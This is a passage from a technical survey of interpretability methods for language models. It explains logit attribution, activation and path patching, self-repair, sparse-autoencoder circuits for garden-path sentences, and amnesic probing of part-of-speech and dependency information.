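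Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences where grammar identifies the word that should matter, such as the head noun of the subject when the model chooses between "has" and "have". In GPT-2 Small, the method's highest-scoring tokens matched that word more often than those of methods that use gradients or delete input words. Correcting for the mixing helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction. A match with grammar is only indirect evidence that a split is right, because a model can use other cues. They left out two sets of sentences because many of the subjects began with a word like "many", which also shows that the subject is plural.

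Oh and Schuler don't need to estimate the mixing. They carry a separate vector for every input token through the whole network. At the start, the vector at "the" belongs entirely to "the". In each attention step, they apply the weights that the model computed for the full text to each token's vector separately. In the feed-forward step, they replace the non-linear function with its tangent line at the value that actually occurred. The slope multiplies each token's part, and the intercept goes into the bias term. The logits at position $i$ are then

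$$z_i = \sum_{k \le i} z'_{i,k} + b_i$$

where $z'_{i,k}$ is the contribution of token $k$. To measure its importance, they subtract it, apply softmax again and compare the probabilities of the next word:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP} = \log_2 P(\text{next word}) - \log_2 P(\text{next word without } z'_{i,k})$$

A value of 1 means the token's contribution doubles the probability. The attention weights and slopes stay as they were with the token present, so this number still doesn't measure how much the prediction depends on the token.

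Oh and Schuler then asked which kinds of context word matter most to OPT-125M, a model with about 125 million parameters. For each of 162,882 predicted words, they took the context word with the highest ΔLP. They tried to explain that value with a regression, adding predictors one at a time, starting with the most useful. Two predictors measured collocation, the tendency of words to occur together, one in adjacent pairs and the other in whole documents. The others recorded whether the context word and the predicted word had a dependency link, and whether they belonged to mentions of the same person or thing (coreference).

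| Predictor, in order of entry | Coefficient in the final model | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Collocation, adjacent words | 1.220 | 6,151 |
| Collocation, same document | 1.286 | 3,195 |
| Dependency | 1.055 | 1,982 |
| Coreference | 0.123 | 26 |

They conclude that language models rely primarily on collocation, followed by syntax and coreference. The regression supports this less strongly than the last column suggests. Words with a dependency link are often collocations as well, and the regression attributes the overlap to whichever predictor enters first, as in the two-direction example. In the final model, which includes all the predictors, the coefficient for dependency is not much smaller than the one for collocation. The regression also covers only the top context word for each prediction, so it explains the size of the largest contribution but not which word makes it.

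Their next experiment tests whether the words with the highest ΔLP are the ones syntactically linked to a given word. In "Janet will back the bill", for example, "bill" is linked to "back" and "the", so those two should have the highest ΔLP. Across a corpus of newspaper text, 56.2% of the selected words were correct, compared with 29.2% for random choice. Scores were highest for adjectival modifiers (82.6%) and compounds (80.4%), which are also strong collocations, and much lower for determiners (52.0%). Direct objects reached 70.4% even though verbs and their objects are only weak collocations, so syntax seems to matter in its own right here.

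For coreference, proper nouns scored 61.2%, largely because texts repeat names word for word. Personal pronouns scored 26.6%, worse than the 36.8% from choosing the most recent word of the same class.

All these relations hold between a context word and the word being predicted. They don't measure the contribution of a dependency label that the model represents at the current token.

### Carrying a feature through later layers

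Direct logit attribution ignores how later layers process what a component writes to the residual stream. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this processing. It can start at any layer, with any split of the residual stream, for example by input token, attention head or direction. It then carries the parts through the remaining layers while holding the attention weights and the neurons' activations at their original values.

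For a determiner feature after layer 2, this would mean splitting each vector into the part along the feature direction and the remainder, then carrying both through the remaining layers. The unembedding gives each part's contribution, and the two add up to the logit. However, because the attention weights are frozen, this method misses any effect the feature has by changing where a later head attends.

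The feed-forward step again needs a rule for sharing credit. Hong and colleagues divide each neuron's output among the parts with a softmax over the input each part gives that neuron. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged, and two parts give it 2 and −1, so that its output is 1. Oh and Schuler's tangent rule assigns 2 and −1 to the parts, while the softmax rule assigns 0.95 and 0.05. Under both rules the contributions add up exactly to the output, but the softmax rule credits the part that lowered the output with a small positive effect. It also gives a share to a part whose input is zero, because $e^0 = 1$.

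Exact sums therefore can't show which method is better, and Hong and colleagues also test theirs by intervention. In Llama 2 13B, masking the input tokens that their method scored highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient or attention methods. When they kept only the top tokens instead, the methods performed about equally well.

Their closest example of a linguistic category is the language of the prompt. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, they separated the directions that identify the prompt's language from everything else, and carried both parts to the output. For a question about a Dutch mathematician's native language, the remainder favoured "Dutch" whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The language part favoured words such as "the" in English and "nicht" in German. A single subspace and its complement don't overlap, so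 this experiment avoids the problem of dividing credit between categories.

The method can also trace a probe's output back to the input words. Hong and colleagues used it to find the words that made a probe classify a statement as untruthful. When they masked those words in prompts containing false information, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on one test rose from 10.2% to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier masking method. Their method did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. The same calculation could show which earlier words make a probe label a noun as a subject.

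### Splitting a probability by layer

The shares so far have been of a logit, and softmax doesn't preserve them. If "bill" and "law" are the only candidates in the example above, the probability of "bill" is 0.27 after the embedding, 0.62 after layer 1 and 0.88 after layer 2. Both layers widen the gap between the logits by 1.5, but layer 1 adds 0.35 to the probability and layer 2 adds only 0.26. The same increase in the gap has less effect once the probability is high, so a layer's share of the probability depends on the contributions added before it.

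*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses such increments to split a probability exactly. The method integrates the gradient of the target word's probability along a straight line from one layer's vector to the next. That integral equals the difference between the probabilities at the two ends, so each layer's share is the change in the word's logit-lens probability across that layer, which one could get by subtraction. Because these differences add up across layers, Nguyen's objection that logit-lens probabilities don't add up applies only to the probabilities themselves. The split has the advantage of recomputing the normalisation for each vector instead of freezing the scale.

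Nguyen illustrates this with Llama 3.2 1B and the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For "capital", layer 12 receives 0.96 of a total of 1.00. The selected layers run from 12 to 16, so layer 12's share includes everything that happened up to that layer. For "anoi", the last piece of "Hanoi", layer 16 alone receives 0.59. Shares can also be negative, as layer 14's is for "capital" (−0.08).

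Nguyen acknowledges that the shares depend on which layers one selects and do not account for how later layers use a vector. Nguyen proposes checking the shares by disabling layers but reports no results from that test.

### Contributions by word class and dependency label

The logit lens can also show when predictions settle for different kinds of words. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, recorded how highly each layer of Qwen3-0.6B ranked the correct next token, and called a prediction settled once that rank stayed the same for five layers. On average, the last part of speech to settle did so 5.9 layers after the first, in a model with 28 layers. This gap measures when predictions settle rather than how much each layer contributes to them. The averages also leave out predictions that settled before layer 10, where Rathi considers the readings unreliable, and count those that never settled as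 settling at the final layer. Some of the gap may therefore reflect words the model never predicted well.

Layer conductance is a gradient-based method that splits a logit by position within each layer. It moves the input gradually from a blank baseline to the real text and adds up how much the change in each vector moves the logit. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) applies it to GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. The researchers slid a ten-word window along each text, so every word they counted occupied every position once.

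In early layers, the last two positions received about 30% to 40% of the total importance. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer the last word received almost all the importance. Scrambling the words barely changed this pattern. Compared with content words, function words had more of their importance near the end of the window and less at the beginning.

The result at the final layer follows from the architecture, since only the vector at the last position reaches the unembedding. Part of the rise before that occurs because attention gradually moves information to the last position, and conductance is assigned to the position where the information is, not the word it came from. A prediction can therefore rely heavily on earlier words even when the last position has a high share in a late layer.

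The same caution applies to word classes. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) averaged conductance by part of speech in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. In early layers, content words had higher conductance than function words, but in the last layer every class averaged about 0.1. The architecture forces this value for any word, because each word is last in one out of ten ten-word windows. The decline in the differences between classes before the last layer is more informative. It isn't steady, since in Llama 2 the differences grew again around layers 18 to 26.

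*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) measured how much each attention head and feed-forward step of Llama 2 7B contributed to the residual stream for each token in 1,000 sentences, then plotted the resulting profiles in two dimensions. Function words formed separate clusters by part of speech, while content words mostly fell into one large cluster. The profiles depended more on the current token's part of speech than on the next token's. But a class such as determiners contains very few words, so its cluster may reflect the word "the" as much as the grammatical category. The study also doesn't convert these contributions to internal vectors into shares of a logit.

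Only Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, 2025) give shares for both parts of speech and dependency labels, but they split a sentence embedding, not a prediction. Their model represents a sentence by the average of its token vectors. They describe each token vector as a combination of a few of 64 learned directions, and score each direction by multiplying its average strength by its alignment with the sentence vector. They then divide each direction's score among the parts of speech of the tokens that activate it, and separately among those tokens' dependency labels.

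Nouns, verbs and proper nouns had the largest shares among parts of speech, and roots, subjects and objects had the largest among dependency labels. Some directions had negative scores, which Tehenan and colleagues attribute to overlap between directions, as in the joint fit above. The part-of-speech and dependency figures are two ways of dividing the same total, so adding them together would count everything twice.

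### Position and content in GPT-2's first layer

Position and word identity can be separated unusually cleanly in the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small, because the input there is still the sum of a token vector and a position vector. If the scale of the normalisation is nearly constant, which it is in this layer, the attention score is also a sum of a token part and a position part. Softmax exponentiates the scores and so turns the sum into a product:

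$$\alpha_i = \frac{p_i\, f_i}{\sum_j p_j\, f_j}$$

For a given current token, $p_i$ depends on the position of token $i$ and $f_i$ on its word. Suppose there are two earlier tokens, with position factors 3 and 1 and word factors 1 and 2. If their words were identical, position alone would give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The word factors change these to 0.6 and 0.4. Because the two factors multiply, there is no unique way to say how much of the 0.6 is due to position.

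Six of the layer's twelve heads have a similar positional pattern, which fades over about 50 tokens. Their combined output is close to a weighted average of the recent words and depends little on their order. Three other heads attend mainly to the previous five tokens, and two attend to earlier copies of the current token. This simple split no longer works in later layers, where the vectors already mix position with content. Position here means a token's place in the input, not its relative place in a story.

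### Contributions that are tolerated noise

A contribution can be large without serving any purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer model they trained at Anthropic. The model has no normalisation, so each logit is the exact sum of three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention, and one through the feed-forward step.

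In one example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the feed-forward path to "ATION". "E" still gets the highest total because all three give it a fairly high score.

The token "IN", considered without its position, contributes most to "utions", which never follows it in the training data. Turner and colleagues explain such connections as interference. The model has to fit many more connections into its vectors than the vectors have dimensions, so some come out strong by accident. Training does little to remove them as long as other paths outweigh them.

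To separate useful connections from noise, they use two further measurements. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove a connection. Effectiveness estimates how much a connection changes the output probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists the connection's contributions to all the logits, and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$. A connection that adds the same amount to every logit scores zero, and one that raises only a very unlikely token scores close to zero. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest connections from the same token, and it is harmful on average.

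A large contribution from position can also be misleading, because another contribution may offset it. After replacing the feed-forward step with 4,096 learned features, Turner and colleagues found one that is activated by a newline token combined with code earlier in the text. Its largest positive direct inputs came from position vectors, but position also reached the feature through attention, where it had almost exactly the opposite effect. The two inputs added up to a nearly constant amount, so ranking the direct inputs by size would wrongly suggest that position drives the feature.

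Written out as separate connections, the model has about 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, while removing the 70% with the smallest raw size did far more damage. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and at least ten times more effective than any harmful connection of the same type. In contrast, both helpful and harmful connections occurred at every raw size.

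## Separating direct from indirect effects by intervention

Splitting a logit into contributions changes nothing in the model. To measure how much a prediction depends on a component, a researcher has to change the component's output and run the rest of the model on the altered vectors. This also changes the outputs of later layers, so the logit can move by much more or much less than the component's own contribution.

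### Total, direct and indirect effects

A component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward step, can affect the output directly or through later layers:

```
component ─────────────────────► output
    │                              ▲
    └───────► later layers ────────┘
```

Let $a$ be the component's normal output, $a'$ a replacement, and $m(a)$ the output of the later layers when the component outputs $a$. If $Y$ is the logit we care about, the replacement has three effects:

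$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(a', m(a')) - Y(a, m(a)) \\
\text{direct} &= Y(a', m(a)) - Y(a, m(a)) \\
\text{indirect} &= Y(a, m(a')) - Y(a, m(a))
\end{aligned}$$

To measure the total effect, we let the later layers respond to the replacement. For the direct effect, we hold those layers at their outputs from the normal run, even though their input has changed. For the indirect effect, we let them respond to the replacement but keep the component's own addition to the final vector at its normal value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies definitions of this kind to transformers. The definitions come from mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics.

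Suppose a component raises the logit of "bill" by 2 directly, and a later layer responds with −1.5. The component's total effect is only 0.5. Two quite different mechanisms can produce these numbers, assuming that the rest of the model adds nothing:

| Mechanism | Run | Component adds | Later layer adds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Normal | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Erasure | Component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
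| Backup | Normal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup | Component removed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under erasure, the later layer cancels most of what the component writes, whereas under backup it adds nothing until the component is removed, and then largely replaces it. In both cases, direct logit attribution gives the component 2 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.5, so the two mechanisms can be distinguished only by comparing the later layer's contribution with and without the component.

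### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching measures total effects. For example, the original opening might be "The mother behind the cars", which should continue with "approves" and not "approve", and the alternative "The mothers behind the cars". To test one attention head, we run the model on the alternative and save the head's output. We then run the model on the original, replace the head's output with the saved one, and let everything after it run as usual. The total effect is the resulting change in the gap between the two verbs' logits. Since the openings differ only in the number of the subject, the effect excludes anything the head does that is unrelated to number.

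Path patching confines the change to one route, from a sender to a receiver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) sets it out as four runs:

1. Run the alternative and save the sender's output.
2. Run the original and save the output of every component.
3. Run the original with the sender's output from run 1. Hold all later components at their values from run 2, except the receiver, which responds to the change. Save the receiver's new output.
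4. Run the original again with only the receiver's output replaced, and let everything after it respond.

If the receiver is the logits themselves, the third run already gives the direct effect. The table shows where each activation comes from.

| Part of the model | Activation patching | Path patching to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the head | Original run | Original run |
| The head | Alternative run | Alternative run |
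| Later attention heads | Recomputed | Original run |
| Later feed-forward steps | Recomputed | Original run, or recomputed |
| Logits | Recomputed | Recomputed |

Wang and colleagues recompute the feed-forward steps, so by a "direct" effect they mean one that does not pass through another attention head. McGrath and colleagues hold the feed-forward steps fixed as well, so the two methods can give different direct effects for the same head.

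Path patching helps determine whether one component affects another directly or only through a third. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching the whole first component gives the same result in both cases. Patching only the direct path between the two components gives different results.

Wang and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 Small, with openings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On average, the model gave "Mary" a logit 3.56 higher than "John". For the alternatives, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated. Patching the path from each head to the logits revealed three heads in the tenth and eleventh of the model's 12 layers that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, and two that lower the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". They then patched the paths from earlier heads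 to the queries of the copying heads and found four heads that steer the copying heads' attention away from "John". These four affect the prediction through later heads, so their direct contribution to the logits would not reveal their role.

The result also depends on what replaces the original output. Setting an output to zero is arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. When they removed components altogether, they replaced each output with its average over reference sentences. This removes only the information that varies among those sentences. If all their subjects were singular, for example, the average would still encode "singular", and the test would not measure its effect.

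### Why the two effects may not add up

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total if "direct" means only the route straight from the component to the logits and the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, because the logit is a sum of what each component writes. They may not add up when a non-linear step combines the routes. That step could be the normalisation, the softmax if we measure a probability, or a feed-forward step that counts as part of the direct route, as it does for Wang and colleagues.

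Suppose a head writes a signal of strength 1 for "singular subject" and a later head copies it at the same strength. A feed-forward step reads the sum $s$ of the two signals and raises the logit of "approves" by $3\min(1, s)$. Normally $s$ is 2, so the logit rises by 3. If we block only the first head's own signal or only the copy, $s$ falls to 1 and the logit doesn't change, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. But replacing the first head removes both signals and lowers the logit by 3, so the total effect is −3.

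*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, so the two always sum to the total. In this example, the whole −3 would count as indirect under that rule, although blocking the indirect route alone has no effect.

The same difficulty arises between components. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of $n$ components would require a run for every subset, or $2^n$ runs. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, that is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ runs.

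### How much later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this did less damage than losing the layer's direct contribution alone would have done, even though later layers also lost an input they normally use.

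Both mechanisms from the table occurred. After the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, and late feed-forward steps, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Each response's share changed with depth. When the researchers intervened at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from reduced erasure by the feed-forward steps.

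Early layers had the opposite profile, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. Ranking layers by direct contribution would therefore overrate many middle and late layers and miss the early ones.

Compensation also occurs when a single head is removed on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed heads one at a time in several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose above its original value.

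Perhaps 30% of this repair involves no later layer at all, because it comes from the change of scale in the final normalisation, as in the earlier RMSNorm example. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scale before and after the removal, and $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect,

$$\Delta \mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

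Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with a value from other text, and in every case when it was replaced with zero.

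McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the component that produces it in the intact model or with the components that would take over if it were removed. The measurements can't settle this question. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally produces "bill" has good reason to look at the direct contribution, but one who wants to know what would happen without the component needs the total effect.

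### Neurons that affect grammar

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues were among the first to apply mediation analysis to syntax in transformers, in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They tested five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, and two other models on 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures the verb immediately follows its subject ("The athlete confuses"), and in others words come between them ("The mother behind the cars approves").

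Their outcome is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and their total effect is the relative change in this ratio when they switch the subject between singular and plural. A model that prefers the right form by 50 to 1 for both numbers would have a total effect of 50 × 50 − 1 = 2,499. The average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised these averages, and phrases containing another noun lowered them.

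Finlayson and colleagues then left the sentence unchanged and set one neuron to the value it would have had with the other subject. They call the result an indirect effect because it is the part of the *subject's* effect that passes through the neuron. It is also the neuron's total effect, because it includes the neuron's influence on the output both directly and through later layers.

Finlayson and colleagues averaged the effect over the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effect grew steadily towards the top layer. When other words separated them, it had one peak in the first layer and a larger one in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The researchers infer that GPT-2 has two separate mechanisms, but some of the difference may come from the architecture. If they replaced the neurons only at the subject's position, the effect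 on a later prediction has to vanish at the top, because no attention step remains to carry it to later positions. When the verb is adjacent, the model predicts it from the subject's own vector, so the effect doesn't have to vanish. Their control, a model with random weights, does not rule out this explanation.

In a layer near the top of GPT-2 Medium, structures that linguists would consider similar shared more of their strongest neurons. Results for attention heads were not consistent. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), causal research on mechanisms shared between constructions still mostly compares token positions, and few studies look at individual heads.

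An intervention can also harm a model's grammar only because it harms prediction in general. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, controlled for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer whose inputs to the activation function had the most irregular distribution, and set those inputs to zero whenever they were negative. As a control, they did the same to the 40% with the most regular distributions, which harmed overall prediction about as much. Only the first intervention caused large drops on grammar tests. Compared with the control, it made determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. These are the classes of the words being predicted, so the result doesn't measure how much a prediction depends on the current word's part of speech.

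### Estimating effects with gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every component, which soon becomes impractical with thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the total effects at once. It multiplies the change in each component's output by the slope of the outcome at the original value:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

A single backward pass gives all the slopes. The estimate is good if the outcome changes linearly, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. In the two-signal example, the feed-forward step is saturated at $s = 2$, so the slope is zero and the estimated effect of replacing the first head is zero instead of −3. Integrated gradients instead average the slope over intermediate values. As the first head's signal falls from 1 to 0 and its copy falls with it, the slope is 0 for the first half and 6 for the second. The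 average is 3, which gives the correct effect of −3.

Gradients can also follow a chosen path. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) start with a vector $n$ that picks out a difference between two logits, such as "approves" minus "approve". If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices with which an earlier and a later head transform the vectors they attend to, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, then

$$W_1^\top W_2^\top W_U^\top n$$

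is the feature direction for the path through both heads. The more a token's vector points along it, the more that path favours "approves". As in *DePass*, the attention weights stay fixed. For non-linear steps, Dunefsky and Cohan again use the slope.

### Sparse autoencoders and garden-path sentences

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for studying grammar. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a layer's vector $x$ as a combination of many learned features, few of them active at once:

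$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while most entries of $f$ are zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction in the model. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder is trained without linguistic labels, so researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

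*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies Pythia-70m using autoencoders with 32,768 features each. Its test cases are garden-path sentences, which suggest one structure and turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", a comma can come next if "bill" is the object of "signed", or "was" can come next if "bill" is the subject of the next clause. The model assigned a higher probability to the comma. After "The guitarist knew the song", it assigned a higher probability to "was", which makes "song" a subject, than to a full stop.

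They used 24 sentences of each kind. With integrated gradients, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the difference in probability between the two continuations. Features whose estimated effect was above a threshold formed a circuit, the part of the model that supposedly performs the task. The circuit for the "signed" sentences had 65 features, and the one for the "knew" sentences had 155. Most of these features were in the embeddings and the first two layers, and responded to a single word such as "the". Some features in the last layers tracked grammatical relations, such as subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses.

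These circuits do not reproduce the model's behaviour. Faithfulness compares the preference when only the circuit is active with the full model's preference, and a score of 1 means they match. It was 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" sentences. The second score suggests that the threshold excluded many weaker features that together reduce the preference in the full model. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features.

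The next test gives more direct evidence that the grammatical features affect the prediction. At the last noun of the "signed" sentences, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to zero, and they moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun to the verb. The model then preferred "was". The opposite changes reversed its preference in the "knew" sentences, and changing the same number of random features had no effect. So information close to the labels "subject" and "object" can determine the next token even in a very small model. But 2.0 is high compared with the values in ambiguous sentences, where features for both readings were active together and averaged between 0.27 and 0.41. The experiment therefore shows that these features can reverse the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much they normally contribute to it.

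### One direction for syntactic islands

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) look for a single direction instead of a set of features. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Linguists call a structure that blocks such questions a syntactic island. How strongly it blocks them varies with the verbs. In 25 language models, a measure of how well the model handled each phrase correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80.

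In GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5B, they patched the vector $x$ of one sentence using the vector $x'$ of another, but only along a direction $w$ of length one:

$$x \rightarrow x + \left(\langle w, x' \rangle - \langle w, x \rangle\right) w$$

They trained $w$ so that this change makes the model predict the continuation of the other sentence. A direction trained to change the output will often succeed even if the model doesn't normally use it, so they also trained a control direction with the labels flipped and counted only the difference between the two.

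The first set of directions came from ordinary pairs such as "I saw what she got", which can end there, and "I saw that she got", which needs an object. Boguraev and Mahowald then applied these directions to 33 phrases with two verbs. The better a model handled a question built on a phrase, the stronger the directions' effect on that phrase. This suggests that the model uses the same mechanism for both constructions and that islands partly block it. The effects in attention appeared at earlier sites than those in the feed-forward steps, which fits with attention moving the information and the feed-forward steps processing it.

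To find the block itself, they trained directions on acceptable and unacceptable phrases and tested them on phrases left out of training. In Pythia and Qwen, the effect was weak until the last position. In GPT-2, it became strong soon after the first verb, before the model had processed the second. The words may explain this early effect, since a simple classifier sorted 75% of the 16 phrases correctly from the first verb alone and all of them from the whole first verb phrase. The direction may partly encode what kind of verb came first, such as whether it takes an object. Because later layers can still change in response to the patch, the results by layer are total effects and do not separate direct from indirect ones.

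### Do attribution scores predict the effects of removal?

Researchers could skip most interventions if contribution scores predicted their effects well enough. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested such predictions on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method holds the attention weights and neuron activations at their actual values and traces credit backwards through the model. It also scores how strongly each component affects later attention and feed-forward steps.

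To check these scores, they subtracted a component's output from the input of all later attention steps, or of all later feed-forward steps, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and this damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward steps. The agreement is strong, but they tested only five components per layer, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, which are easier to rank than five with similar scores. The damage is also averaged over all kinds of text, so the ranking might not hold for a single grammatical distinction.

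On the sentences about Mary and John, contribution and causal effect did not match. Heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small received a lot of credit, but they received just as much when no name was repeated and there was nothing to work out. Chen and colleagues compare these heads to a constant bias. Many of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by patching lost their credit in the sentences without repetition. High credit on a single sentence therefore can't show that a component is doing something specific to that sentence. Showing this requires comparison with a matched sentence, as in patching.

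Arora and colleagues train the scores on interventions instead of deriving them from the model's weights. At each training step, their method picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components at their normal values, and moves the others towards their values on an alternative input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original preference. This produces a ranking in which every smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones.

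They tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task. If $D_k$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative's answer with $k$ components kept, and $D_0$ and $D_n$ are the differences with none and all of them kept, faithfulness is

$$\frac{D_k - D_0}{D_n - D_0}$$

The benchmark score is the area under this curve as the share of kept components rises to 100%. The new method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a higher score doesn't mean a closer match. A circuit can raise its score by leaving out components that suppress the right answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness has no upper limit, and add a measure based only on whether the circuit still favors the right answer, with more weight given to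 small circuits. By that measure, their method is either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on which kind of component it ranks.

In the same comparison, the weaker gradient methods, which take little compute, ranked attention heads much as the new method did but ranked feed-forward steps differently. Patching components one at a time gave rankings close to the new method's for both. Gradient estimates are therefore least trustworthy for questions about feed-forward steps, such as how much a prediction depends on the one in a particular layer.

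## Erasing a linguistic category and measuring the damage

Patching a head or a neuron measures how much a prediction depends on that one component. A category such as part of speech can be spread over many components, so measuring how much predictions depend on the whole category requires removing it from the model's vectors. A researcher edits the vectors at one layer until a linear classifier can no longer recover the label, runs the rest of the model on the edited vectors, and measures how much worse the predictions become.

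### The test and its two controls

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) named this test and applied it to BERT. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed. If they don't, the rest of the model probably doesn't depend on the information in that form.

A drop in accuracy proves little on its own, because almost any damage to the vectors will cause one. The first control therefore removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this lowers accuracy as much as the erasure did, the erasure gives no evidence that the category mattered.

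The second control tests whether the damage comes from losing the label itself or from losing information correlated with it. For instance, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so erasing the role may also remove some information about position. Elazar and colleagues restored the correct ("gold") labels by adding 32 numbers to the end of each edited vector, with a different learned set for each label. They trained only these numbers and the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage.

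BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Elazar and colleagues tested it on hidden words and on visible ones, which it only has to reproduce. In both tests, the label belongs to the word BERT predicts. In a causal model like the story model, which continues a text, the label belongs to the word before the predicted one, so the percentages for BERT don't carry over.

### Removing directions in rounds

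To erase a label, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier with weights $C$ to predict the label, then edited every vector:

$$x \rightarrow (I - C^{+}C)\,x$$

Here $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$, a generalised inverse that also exists for non-square matrices. The edit deletes every direction the classifier uses, so the classifier gives all words the same scores. A new classifier may still predict the label from other directions, so they trained one on the edited vectors and repeated the process until its accuracy was within one point of always guessing the most common label.

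Each round removes up to one direction per label. For the 41 dependency labels, 18 rounds removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in percent when the last layer was edited and the words were visible.

| | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Directions removed | 738 | 585 | 264 |
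| Accuracy before | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| After erasure | 7.05 | 12.31 | 61.92 |
| After random removal | 12.31 | 56.47 | 89.65 |
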